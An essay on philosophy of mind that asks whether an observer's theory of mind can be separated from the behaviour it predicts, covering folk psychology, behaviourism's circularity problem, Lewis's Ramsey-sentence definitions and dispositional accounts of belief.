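# Can an observer's theory of mind be separated from the behaviour it predicts?

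## What an observer assumes in attributing a belief

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by what they believe, want, intend and feel. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and "commonsense psychology" and "belief-desire psychology" mean roughly the same thing. Courts depend on it when they ask what a defendant knew, as do people guessing when a friend will arrive. Researchers have looked for it in infants, chimpanzees and, more recently, language models. Anyone who practises it makes assumptions about how mental states arise, how they affect each other and what they lead people to do. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate those assumptions from the behaviour they predict, partly because the question has several meanings.

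Suppose a woman gets up from the sofa, walks into the kitchen and opens the fridge. Someone watching her says, "She believes there is beer in there." The observer mentions only one belief, but is also assuming a good deal that they have not seen.

The observer assumes that she wants a beer rather than the milk, and that she wants it more than she wants to stay on the sofa. The observer also credits her with the further beliefs that the fridge is in the kitchen, that its door opens, and that the bottles inside hold beer. The last of these is easy to overlook. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) imagines a man called Joe who knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a type of beer. It is hard to say whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge.

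The observer also assumes that she acquired her belief somehow, perhaps by seeing the bottles, buying them or hearing about them from a flatmate, and that she has not forgotten it. To connect her beliefs and wants to her walk, the observer needs a decision rule, an assumed function from what people believe and want to what they choose. The everyday rule is roughly that people do what they think will get them what they want. Applying it presupposes that her walk was the relevant kind of choice. According to the latest revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), Peter Carruthers argues in *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) that the belief-desire model does not explain habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions well. If she opens the fridge at nine every evening without thinking, the observer may have chosen the wrong kind of explanation.

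An observer who attributes to Joe the belief that there is beer in his fridge will expect more than a walk to the fridge. Joe should also offer a beer to a thirsty guest, say yes if someone asks whether there is any, and be surprised to find the shelf empty. But each expectation holds only under certain conditions, which Schwitzgebel describes as tacit "if" clauses. Joe will agree that there is beer in his fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is physically able to answer and has not decided to lie. He may keep quiet because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, and nobody would conclude that he had lost the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any single principle unites these excuses. People judge them by a practised feel for the subject, so the observer could not list all the assumptions even if asked.

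### The terms

In the philosopher's sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. This does not imply doubt or deep reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, for example, but rarely think about it. People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a general form for such states, "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition. The woman believes that there is beer in the fridge, while her flatmate might hope, doubt or fear that there is. Desire is also an attitude of this kind, in which a person wants the proposition to be true.

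A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the jar. Placing it in water is the trigger, and dissolving is the manifestation. Similarly, the woman may be disposed all evening to say "there's beer in the fridge" if asked, even if nobody asks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three minimum conditions, on the standard view, for attributing minds to others. An observer must represent the other person's attitude, to distinguish believing from hoping, and its content, to distinguish a belief about beer from one about milk. The observer must also understand how attitudes interact. For example, believing there is beer in the fridge leads someone to go there only if she also has a suitable desire, such as wanting a beer.

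Children do not acquire all these abilities at the same time. In a well-known test, a child watches a puppet called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out, and the experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. In the original study, no child between three and four answered correctly. Most children in the populations psychologists have studied start to pass such tests between three and five. But Apperly and Butterfill, summarising later work in 2009, reported that older children who pass still have trouble understanding how beliefs combine with desires. A child can apparently attribute the right belief to Maxi and still have trouble predicting what he will do.

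"Theory of mind" has two uses. It can mean a body of assumptions, such as those listed above for the woman and the fridge, or it can mean the capacity to attribute mental states at all. Psychologists generally mean the capacity when they ask whether a child or an animal "has" a theory of mind. Both uses go back to the paper that introduced the phrase, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined having a theory of mind as crediting oneself and others with mental states. They argued that such a system of inferences is properly called a theory because nobody observes the states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do.

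Premack and Woodruff tested whether a chimpanzee could attribute mental states. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. Some bananas hung out of reach overhead, some lay outside the bars, and in two of the scenes a box stood in his way. They paused each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one showing the man solving his problem. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the problem with a box full of cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the man, but they accepted that this experiment alone could not rule out that she was completing a sequence familiar from her own life.

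Premack and Woodruff also set aside, for now, whether Sarah's theory was good or complete. That question is about the assumptions she makes when she attributes beliefs, and it stays open even if she clearly can attribute them. Two observers can both attribute beliefs and still disagree about how beliefs work.

### Folk psychology as a theory

The classic reason for calling the assumptions a theory comes from an invented story in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and about one another's behaviour, including what their spoken words meant, but who had no notion of inner thoughts. He called their language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had explained much mental talk in terms of dispositions. In the story, a genius named Jones notices that people behave intelligently both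 when they think out loud and when they are silent, so the talking cannot be what makes their behaviour intelligent.

Jones proposes that spoken words are the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he models on speech. A hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. According to Jones, the true cause of the eating, given the hunger, is an inner counterpart of that sentence, which could have occurred even if the man had said nothing. Inner episodes resemble sentences in having meaning, or being about things, but Jones adds that they involve no wagging of a hidden tongue and make no sound.

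For Sellars, thoughts introduced in this way are related to behaviour roughly as molecules are related to the pressure and volume of a gas. Nobody can define them in observational terms, but it is part of the logic of the concept that behaviour is evidence for them. Jones later trains his companions to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour, so they come to use the language of the theory to describe themselves too. Partly for this reason, Sellars thought it "most misleading" to say flatly that concepts of thinking are theoretical. He claimed only that the contrast between theory and observation helps clarify them.

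Later writers have been less cautious in claiming that folk psychology is a theory and that people understand each other by applying it. This view is now called theory-theory, a label Adam Morton introduced in 1980 to make the point that the view is itself a theory and could be wrong. Defenders of theory-theory disagree about whether folk psychology is inborn, whether children build it from evidence much as scientists do, and whether it consists of laws or something more like an adjustable model. The main rival view is that observers use their own minds to simulate other people's.

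David Lewis gave the most explicit account of what the theory would contain. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he proposed collecting every platitude that is common knowledge about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another. Many would describe how someone in a given combination of mental states, receiving a given stimulus, tends to go into certain further states and make certain movements. For example, someone who wants beer, believes there is some in the fridge and has a clear path to the kitchen tends to walk there. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis compared this shared knowledge to grammar. Speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one without being able to state the rules, and people can likewise recognise which explanations of behaviour fit folk psychology without being able to state its principles. This would explain why the observer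 has trouble finishing the list of assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lewis simply assumed ordinary people think of mental states in terms of their causal roles, when this is an empirical question and a philosopher's intuitions are a poor guide to the answer.

Theory-theorists also disagree about what an observer is committed to when applying the theory. On "heavy-duty" readings, the remark about the woman implies that a state inside her, with the content that there is beer in the fridge, helped cause her walk. Jerry Fodor read folk psychology this way, as did Lewis, who took mental states to be physical, specifically neural, states and thought folk psychology was largely right about them. If nothing in her came close to filling that role, a heavy-duty reader would have to call the remark false, even if it had accurately predicted what she did that evening.

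"Light-duty" readings drop that commitment or stay neutral about it. In the best-known one, Daniel Dennett treated talk of beliefs and desires as a stance that an observer adopts because it gives quick, rough predictions of many kinds of system. On his view, beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity, which can't be found by cutting an object open but are very useful for predicting when it will tip over.

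### Four questions in one

The question "can the observer's theory be separated from the behaviour?" has no single answer, partly because of the disagreement about inner causes. It contains at least four different questions, and the example of the woman at the fridge illustrates each.

1. *Definition:* can an observer restate the attribution in terms of behaviour alone? One would try to replace "she believes there is beer in the fridge" with a list of what she would do and say, leaving out what she wants and what else she believes.
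2. *Existence:* would there be beliefs without the observer's scheme? Salt dissolved in water long before anyone had the idea of solubility, and one can ask whether she would likewise have had her belief if nobody had ever thought of people as believers.
3. *Evidence:* does behaviour fix which scheme is right? One observer thinks she expects to find beer and wants to drink it, another that she expects none and wants to make sure, and it is not obvious that everything she does and would do must favour one of them.
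4. *Prediction:* could an observer do as well without the scheme? A flatmate who has merely noticed that she opens the fridge at nine every evening will be right about tonight.

A philosopher can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Lewis, for example, answers no on definition. He took the role that defines a mental state to include its effects on other mental states as well as on movement, so on his account, attributing a mental state does more than describe outward behaviour. He answers yes on existence, because he took the state to be a neural one, and a person's neurons do not depend on anybody's theory.

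Predicting behaviour can be separated from defining belief just as easily. Premack and Woodruff, who championed theory of mind, accepted that expectations in highly familiar situations rest on simple association. The flatmate with the nine o'clock pattern is one such case. An observer can predict what she will do without any view about her beliefs, and doing so doesn't change what "believes" means.

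According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett held that attributions of belief are irredeemably indeterminate, so as far as evidence goes, an observer's theory of mind cannot be separated from the behaviour it predicts. For prediction, he thought the two could be separated in principle, because an ideal physics could forecast a person's every movement without mentioning beliefs. But he granted that folk psychology has great practical value for observers who lack such a physics. Whether behaviour can be predicted without attributing beliefs therefore depends on who is predicting, how much they know and how long they have.

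The four questions are not wholly independent, though. If attributing a belief only described how someone behaves and would behave, a complete record of that behaviour would settle which attributions are true. So a yes to the question about definition implies a yes to the one about evidence. The converse doesn't hold, because behaviour might be enough to show which account of a person's mind is correct even if the account is about something other than behaviour. Similarly, readings of pressure and volume can support a claim about molecules without being what the claim means.

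## Why a belief has no behaviour of its own

If an observer could restate "he believes it will rain" as a list of things the man does or would do, they could explain what the attribution means without a theory of mind. Philosophical behaviourists hoped to give such restatements. Markus Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, separates two parts of their view. They held that statements about mental states can, in principle, be translated into statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. They also held that being in a mental state consists in having such dispositions and sometimes showing them, and they expected the translation to establish this. Most philosophers now think the translation fails, most often on the grounds that it is circular.

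Suppose a man leaving for work has an umbrella by his door. He believes either that it will rain or that it won't, and he wants either to stay dry or, after a week of hot weather, to get wet.

| | He wants to stay dry | He wants to get wet |
|---|---|---|
| **He believes it will rain** | takes the umbrella | leaves it |
| **He believes it will not rain** | leaves it | leaves it |

The top row contains both acts, so believing that it will rain is not tied to either one. The left-hand column also contains both, so neither is wanting to stay dry. If he leaves the umbrella behind, he may expect rain and look forward to it, or he may expect sunshine and hate getting wet. These two pairs share neither a belief nor a desire, yet they lead to the same act. Watching him for longer might provide evidence of which pair he has, but the behaviourist needs to define the belief in terms of behaviour.

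Taking the umbrella looks more informative because it appears in only one cell, but the table is correct only if some unstated assumptions hold. He must think that umbrellas keep rain off and that this one works, and he must prefer not to carry it for nothing. If he had borrowed it from a colleague and wanted to return it, he would take it even under a clear sky. If he thought it leaked, he might leave it behind in a downpour. What a mental state leads an agent to do depends on the agent's other mental states, which philosophers call the holism of the mental.

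### The circle

The philosopher Peter Geach used this dependence against Gilbert Ryle in *Mental Acts* (1957). Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain, so he leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Geach replied, in a passage Ullin Place (1999) quotes in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, that this is rain-expecting behaviour only if the gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who wanted it ruined might hear the same forecast and do something else. Geach also mentioned Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Anyone who didn't know about the penance would hardly have guessed that he expected rain. Johnson belongs in the top right-hand cell of the table.

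Place notes that Geach left out the converse point, made by many others, that nobody can predict what a man will do from what he wants without some idea of how he thinks he can get it. The argument against defining belief by behaviour uses both points.

1. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want and on what else they believe.
2. A correct definition of the belief in terms of behaviour must therefore mention those wants and other beliefs.
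3. What a want leads someone to do depends in turn on what they believe and on what else they want, so a correct definition of the want must mention beliefs.
4. Anyone who defines belief in this way therefore ends up using the word "believes", or some other mental word that they can explain only by using it.

In *Method in Philosophical Psychology*, his 1975 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Paul Grice tried a series of definitions of belief. He began with the idea that someone believes a proposition if they are disposed to act as if it were true. To explain "as if it were true", he suggested that whenever the person wants some end, they are disposed to act in ways that will achieve it if the proposition is true, rather than in ways that will achieve it if the proposition is false. This version defines belief partly in terms of wanting, so it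 does not define belief by behaviour alone.

The definition is also wrong, because people misjudge what will work. A man who expects rain and wants to stay dry may pick up a paper parasol because he thinks it is waterproof. The definition therefore has to mention what he *believes* will achieve his end, so it uses "believes" to define "believes". The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed something very like Grice's uncorrected draft in 1946, and Roderick Chisholm raised the same kind of objection in *Perceiving* (1957). His example was people who went over Niagara Falls wanting to survive and believing, correctly, that the water below is deep, even though going over the falls was not a good way to survive.

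Grice found the same problem with defining wanting. He first proposed that someone wants an end if they are disposed to act in ways that will bring it about. For the reason just given, this has to be changed to ways that they believe will bring it about. Even then, the definition holds only if the end doesn't conflict with something they want more, so it uses "wants" to define "wants". Grice concluded that a behaviourist's definition of either "believes" or "wants" is circular in two ways, because it uses the word being defined and also uses the other word, whose own definition depends on the first.

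A circular definition can still be true. Lewis gave the example of defining the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause, and red as the property that tends to cause that sensation. Both definitions might be correct, though nobody could learn what either word means from them alone. Grice's corrected drafts may likewise be true of everyone who believes or wants anything, but an observer still needs mental words to use them, and defining belief by behaviour was meant to remove that need.

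Some philosophers took Geach's examples to refute the idea that beliefs are dispositions. Place disagreed and pointed to Ohm's law, by which the current in a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance. A current of two amps may come from ten volts across five ohms or from twenty volts across ten, much as different pairs of beliefs and desires can lead someone to leave the umbrella by the door. Place's comparison shows that a disposition can depend on others for its effects and still be a disposition. But it doesn't provide the missing definition of belief. Physicists can define voltage without mentioning resistance, as the work needed to move a unit of charge from one point to another, but according to the circularity argument, nobody can define belief without mentioning desire.

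### Saying so

The behaviourist might answer that each belief does have one kind of behaviour of its own, which is saying so. A man who expects rain will say yes if someone asks him "Is it going to rain?", whether he dreads the rain or longs for it. Assent seems to be the same across the top row of the table.

Schlosser considers the simplest version of this, that someone believes a proposition if and only if they would assert it when asked. It needs the same kind of exceptions as Joe's readiness to say that there is beer in his fridge. A behaviourist can avoid listing the exceptions by referring only to a disposition to assert, since something can block a disposition without removing it. Schlosser accepts that this deals with the counterexamples, but thinks it doesn't explain why they arise. A wish for secrecy can stop someone from voicing a belief, and he argues that this is part of what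 beliefs and wishes are, so an account of belief that left it out would be incomplete.

If belief is defined as assent, the definition also covers liars, who say the same words as honest people without believing them. Restricting it to sincere assent would exclude liars but make the definition circular, since assenting sincerely means saying yes because one believes it, or at least intending to say what one believes.

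Chisholm found a further difficulty, which would remain even if everyone were honest and willing to speak. Assent to a sentence is evidence of a belief about rain only if the sentence is about rain. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had suggested that a person believes there are unicorns if, among other things, they are disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. Chisholm replied that noises and marks refer to things only because people use them to do so. A behaviourist therefore also has to explain what it means for a word to refer to something without mentioning anyone's beliefs.

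Rudolf Carnap had offered an explanation of this kind. He proposed that a predicate means, for a speaker, the general condition an object must satisfy for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. Chisholm took applying it to mean something like answering yes to the question "Dog?" when the object is present. He then imagined a German speaker, Karl, who sees a fox, mistakes it for a dog, and says yes when asked "Hund?" On Carnap's definition, the fox satisfies the condition for "Hund", so Karl's word doesn't mean dog.

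Karl may usually be right, but the definition still fails if we amend it to mention only the condition that objects satisfy more often than not when he applies the word. Suppose this fox was the only one he ever met. Since he didn't call it "Fuchs", the amended definition implies that foxes don't satisfy the condition for that word. If Karl believes in unicorns and once takes a horse for one, the definition implies that the horse satisfies the condition for "Einhorn". The obvious correction is to refer to the condition that Karl must *believe* the object satisfies. Carnap later conceded that his account was oversimplified and that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

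### Waiting for an aunt

Chisholm went through these definitions to defend a thesis of the philosopher Franz Brentano, that mental phenomena are directed at objects in a way that nothing merely physical is. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub that didn't exist. Chisholm recast the thesis as a claim about language. People can describe physical things without sentences like the one about looking for an honest man, but to describe belief or perception they need either such sentences or special terms that they would never need for anything physical. A successful definition of belief by behaviour would refute this claim.

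Chisholm thought the best hope of refuting him lay in expectation, which seems simpler than belief and which animals appear to share. One might say that a person expects an event if they are in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its failure to happen would disrupt. One could then replace "fulfil" with the psychologist's notion of reinforcement, and "disrupt" with something like surprise or shock. Chisholm allowed that this might work for a dog that hears a bell and expects food.

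He then applied the definition to a man called Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Jones may meet her and take her for somebody else, in which case her arrival does not fulfil his expectation, or he may meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. The definition therefore has to mention whom Jones takes the person to be. It must also mention where he believes he is, because he may be standing in the railway station, believing it is the bus terminal, and be astonished to find his aunt there. Finally, it must mention what he is looking for and what else he wants, because he may feel no surprise when she fails to appear if he isn't looking for her or has something more pressing on his mind.

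Chisholm showed that several promising definitions fail, and that each repair reintroduces a mental word, but he did not prove that every such definition must fail. He allowed that someone might describe the simplest expectations of infants and animals in terms of reinforcement, and might even analyse belief into those expectations. Until someone did, he thought there was some justification for siding with Brentano.

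A definition that refers to states inside the person can also fail. Hans Reichenbach suggested that someone takes something to be a dog if they are in a bodily state that they are always in when a dog stimulates their senses. Chisholm pointed out that being alive is such a state. Reichenbach then required *all* the neural properties that a person must have whenever a dog stimulates their senses. On that version, nobody could look at a dog and fail to recognise it. Both definitions tie the state to a single kind of stimulus and not to anything else going on in the person.

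### Lewis's way out

Grice drew a different conclusion from the circle. He proposed specifying the laws that involve both believing and wanting, and letting those laws fix what both words mean, instead of defining believing first and then wanting. He added that this might later provide a new kind of explicit definition. Lewis had already worked out a definition of this kind in 1972.

Lewis introduced his method with a story in which a detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story. They understand "X" as whoever did the things the story attributes to X, including the things X did with Y and Z. If the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard,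 and no other three people, did all this, they must conclude that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

In Lewis's proposal, folk psychology takes the place of the detective's story, and "belief", "desire" and "pain" take the place of the three letters. Lewis first joins all the platitudes of folk psychology into one long sentence. He then replaces each mental word in it with a variable, and asserts that there are states that fit the variables and make the whole sentence true. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Finally, Lewis defines each mental state as the one that occupies its place in the sentence.

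A toy theory with one belief and one desire is enough to show how this works. Let *b* be the belief that it will rain and *d* the desire to stay dry, and suppose that folk psychology consists of four platitudes:

- Dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes tend to cause *b*.
- A recent soaking tends to cause *d*.
- *b* and *d* together tend to cause the person to pick up an umbrella.
- Neither *b* nor *d* tends to cause this without the other.

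The wording has to be careful. "Seeing dark clouds" would bring in a mental word, so the platitude mentions only clouds and open eyes. Now replace *b* with x₁ and *d* with x₂, and write "∃x" for "there is some state x such that". The Ramsey sentence is:

> ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [dark clouds before open eyes tend to cause x₁, and a recent soaking tends to cause x₂, and x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause picking up an umbrella, and neither tends to cause this without the other]

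If T(x₁, x₂) is short for everything inside the brackets, the two definitions are:

> S believes that it will rain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) and S is in x₁]
>
> S wants to stay dry if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) and S is in x₂]

Neither definition contains "believes", "wants" or any other mental word to the right of "if and only if". The belief still depends on the desire, as Geach and Chisholm insisted it must, because x₁ leads to an umbrella only when combined with x₂. But the definition refers to the desire only as some state with a certain place in the pattern, and it defines that place and the belief's at the same time, so nobody has to understand either word first.

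Without the platitudes about clouds and soakings, x₁ and x₂ would have exactly the same role, since each would be a state that causes umbrella-taking when combined with the other. Anyone in either state would count as having both the belief and the desire. Even in this small theory, an observer needs assumptions about what causes each state to tell the belief from the desire.

Real folk psychology covers at least one belief for every proposition that somebody might believe. Lewis treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers, rather than giving each belief its own variable. The platitudes then generalise over propositions, so the full definition mentions propositions as well as stimuli, movements and causes.

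On Lewis's account, every belief attribution implies that folk psychology is more or less true, whether or not the observer has ever tried to state it. Someone who explains a man's umbrella by saying "he thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry" cites two facts about him and no laws, but the explanation still implies those laws. The man can have the belief only if one of his states occupies the belief's role, and a state can do that only if it is causally related to other states and to behaviour in roughly the way the platitudes of folk psychology describe.

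### Law or definition

It is not obvious whether "people who expect rain and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas" is a discovery about people or part of what "expect" and "want" mean. Grice struggled with the same question about the old principle that whoever wills the end wills the means, and he was inclined to say both. He thought there were two slightly different ways to introduce a mental word, and that people might be drawn to both.

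He illustrated them with the silly law that anyone in a certain state hollers. One can say that exactly one state makes people holler and name that state "pain". It is then a contingent fact that people in pain holler, since that state might have had other effects. Or one can define being in pain as being in some state or other that makes people holler, which makes it true by definition that people in pain holler. The two formulas above for the umbrella theory are definitions of this second kind. Lewis himself used names, and required that only one set of states fit the theory. If two different trios had fitted the detective's story equally well, he would have been most inclined to say that "X" named nobody.

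Grice preferred to define psychological terms rather than treat them as names. If "judging that snow is white" names one particular state, physiologists might find that the state is a condition of the brain. Smith's judgement at noon that people are out to get him may rest on insufficient evidence, but Grice thought it odd to say the same of the condition of Smith's brain at noon. He also thought that two animals of the same species might well develop different physical systems for the same psychological state. Lewis could accept this second point, because he allowed that different neural states might occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people.

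Grice also worried about which laws to include. It may be a law that the more people want something to be true, the more likely they are to believe it, but this hardly seems part of what "wanting" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives another example. It is a familiar but empirical fact that someone who stares at a coloured surface and then at a white one will have an after-image. By contrast, it is arguably part of the notion of desire that someone who acts on one of two desires will, other things being equal, act on the stronger. Lewis's test, that a platitude must be common knowledge, would probably exclude the law about wishful thinking, if it is one, but might let in some familiar facts that play no part in defining mental terms.

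### If folk psychology is false

In his definitions, Lewis assumes that there are states in the person that play the roles, and that the folk theory describing those roles is roughly true. A plain description of behaviour would not need either assumption.

Lewis didn't need every platitude to be right. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but it still picks out three people well enough. Lewis therefore suggested requiring only that most of the platitudes hold. But if no states come close to fitting, the mental words name nothing. They also fail together, because each gets its meaning from the whole theory, so it would make no sense to find that people have desires but not beliefs.

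According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eliminativist Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that there is every reason to think the principles of folk psychology are false and the states it describes an illusion. He complained that it fits badly with the growing body of theory in other sciences, and later called it a stagnant or degenerating research programme. Alex Rosenberg argued in 2018 that modern neuroscience directly refutes what folk psychology implies about the causes of behaviour. Writers on the subject often compare beliefs to the witches people once blamed for disease. Lewis held that, by definition, either mental states don't exist or most of the platitudes about them are true. An eliminativist can accept this, deny that most of the platitudes are true, and conclude that mental states don't exist.

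The assumption of inner states is easier to attack than the assumption about the platitudes. Many platitudes are modest claims about what people tend to do in certain circumstances. A new theory of neurons is unlikely to refute the claim that people who expect rain and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas, and a theory doesn't become false because nobody has improved it for a long time. But the man might take umbrellas on all the right occasions because of a single process in his brain, no part of which corresponded to the belief or the desire. Lewis's definitions would then imply that he had neither.

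Grice had a more sweeping reply to anyone who wanted to abandon everyday psychology. He argued that people can ask which way of explaining behaviour is better only because they think of themselves as having reasons, and so only from within the everyday theory. He thought that this theory contains what is needed to justify keeping it, and that no rival contains a basis for justifying anything. This may be a good reason to go on using the concepts, but it doesn't show that the causal platitudes are true, as Lewis needs them to be. People could be unable to do without a false theory, and eliminativists have said this about folk psychology, which they suspect people may be born to acquire.

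### Could a behaviourist use the same method?

Schlosser argues that behaviourists can escape the circle in Lewis's way, using the same Ramsey sentences as functionalists. Philosophers have generally assumed that only functionalists can do this. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role between stimuli, other states and behaviour, so they accept states inside the person, whereas behaviourists were supposed to avoid inner mental states.

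Schlosser's argument depends on the causal basis of a disposition. A fragile glass breaks when struck because of its molecular structure, which is the basis of its fragility. Dispositions to behave presumably have bases in the nervous system, and these can interfere with each other. A man who is disposed to fall asleep when tired may also be disposed to become jittery after too much coffee. If he is tired and has drunk a lot of coffee, the basis of the second disposition keeps him from falling asleep. Schlosser proposes that x₁ and x₂ stand for bases of this kind. The behaviourist can then say that a man believes it will rain if he has a state that is the basis of certain behavioural dispositions and interacts with the bases of others in the way the theory describes.

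He suggests that earlier behaviourists missed this because they analysed dispositions as conditional statements about the whole person. The statement "He would take the umbrella if he were going out" includes no basis for the disposition, so the variable has nothing to stand for and there is no way to describe how one disposition interferes with another.

Whether the result is still behaviourism depends on what behaviourists were trying to avoid. Schlosser thinks it is, because he takes behaviourists and functionalists to differ over inner representations, which are states inside a person that carry content, such as that it will rain. Functionalists accept these representations, while the behaviourist he describes attributes the belief to the whole person and mentions inner states only as what underlies that person's dispositions.

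This is a strange place to draw the line if it puts Lewis on the functionalist side. Lewis defined a mental state as a state "of whatever sort" that has the right causes and effects, which does not require an inner representation. He called himself an "ex-Rylean" who kept part of Ryle's legacy, and said he did not know whether he was a functionalist because people disagree so much about the word. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who held a similar view, is equally hard to place. *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes him as granting a good deal to behaviourism while treating mental states as inner causes of behaviour.

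Lewis's and Schlosser's definitions of belief both imply that a person has distinct internal states that interact. If a single process produced all of the man's umbrella-taking, he would satisfy neither definition. So neither defines belief in terms of behaviour alone, although both avoid mental words.

Schlosser's behaviourist may have trouble doing without them. He grants that a disposition to assert something largely captures the content of a belief. But "asserts that it will rain" describes what the man's words mean, and Chisholm's fox example showed how hard it is to explain that without mentioning belief. If the definition instead mentioned only sounds, such as those of the English sentence "it will rain", it would need different sounds for Karl and something other than speech for an infant or a chimpanzee.

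Schlosser defends behaviourism against the charge of circularity but rejects it for other reasons. Someone may intend to move to another town, or to take a master's degree in law, before they have any idea how to do it. He argues that no particular kind of behaviour corresponds to such an intention, and that Lewis's method can't help, because the person does not yet have the beliefs about means that would connect the intention to any action. This argument is less decisive than he suggests, because a woman who intends to move will probably say so if asked. If assertion can capture the content of a belief, it is unclear why it can't do the same for an intention.

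His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people talk to themselves silently and picture things that are not in front of them. A man who says "it will rain" under his breath has shown his disposition to assert it. If he says it only in his head, he seems to express the same belief without behaving in any way. Behaviourists recognise only dispositions and the behaviour that shows them, and a silent remark is neither. Someone who still wants to treat beliefs as dispositions could count silent remarks as showing them, but would then no longer be defining belief by behaviour.

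## Whether attributing a belief is attributing dispositions

Anyone who counts a man's silent thought "it will rain" as showing what he believes has stopped defining belief by behaviour, but can still be a dispositionalist, who holds that believing consists entirely in having dispositions. Almost everybody accepts that a woman who believes there is beer in the fridge is normally disposed to look there when she wants some. Dispositionalists add that believing it is just having enough dispositions of this sort. On their view, the attribution is true because of what she would do, think or feel in various conditions, regardless of what inside her produces those reactions.

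The word "dispositional" also has a weaker use. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is consciously thinking about it and dispositional the rest of the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. A philosopher who takes beliefs to be sentences stored in memory can agree that Harry's belief is usually dispositional in this sense, because the sentence is stored but not in use. A strict dispositionalist may have to deny that occurrent beliefs exist, because a passing thought can show a disposition but isn't one. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls the passing thought a judgement and keeps "belief" for the standing state.

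Having a belief also differs from being ready to form one. Most people who can add will agree within a few seconds that 245 and 382 make 627, but it would be odd to say that they believed it before anyone asked. A gullible man is disposed to believe whatever his neighbour tells him tomorrow, but does not believe it yet. The boundary is not always clear. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, but it is harder to say whether she already believes that there are fewer than 127.

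### Ryle, Marcus and Schwitzgebel

The best-known dispositional account of belief is in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He noticed that people describe beliefs in much the same terms as habits and loyalties. Beliefs can be obstinate or wavering, and people slip into them and give them up. He contrasted belief with knowledge, which he grouped with skills because to know something is to be equipped to get it right. That is why people ask *how* someone knows a thing but *why* she believes it.

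Ryle's example was a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She readily tells herself and others that it is thin, objects if anyone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures possible disasters and warns other skaters. According to Ryle, these reactions are united by the fact that anyone describing them would have to mention thin ice.

Ryle called such an attribution an "inference-ticket", which entitles its holder to move from some facts about the skater to others. He denied that it reports a hidden fact about her. If John Doe knows French and has just read a telegram in French, an observer may infer that he understood it. Likewise, an observer who knows what the skater believes may expect her to keep to the edge, and can explain why she does. The attribution need not be precise. Doe still knows French if he fails to reply when drunk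 or in a panic, and Ryle thought the vagueness of "knows French" did not make it less useful.

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus offered something closer to a definition in *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*. Roughly, a person believes that something is the case if and only if she is disposed, given her desires, needs and external circumstances, to act as if it were. Speaking is only one way of acting, so sincere assent does not settle what she believes, and creatures without language can have beliefs too. Marcus also held that the object of a belief is a possible state of affairs, so nobody can believe that London is both pretty and not pretty. A confused traveller might still believe that it is pretty and also believe that it isn't.

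Marcus's definition depends on the phrase "act as if". In *Of the Ontology of Belief* (2003), the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker objects that rabbits act as if the vitamins in vegetables were good for them, though it would be absurd to credit them with that belief. He adds that a sensible person in Stalin's Russia might have resolved always to act as if Stalin were benevolent, because they did not believe it. Marcus could reply that the Russian would act differently if it were safe. The rabbits are harder to exclude, because saying that they don't act like someone who *believed* the vitamins were good for them explains belief by using the word "believed".

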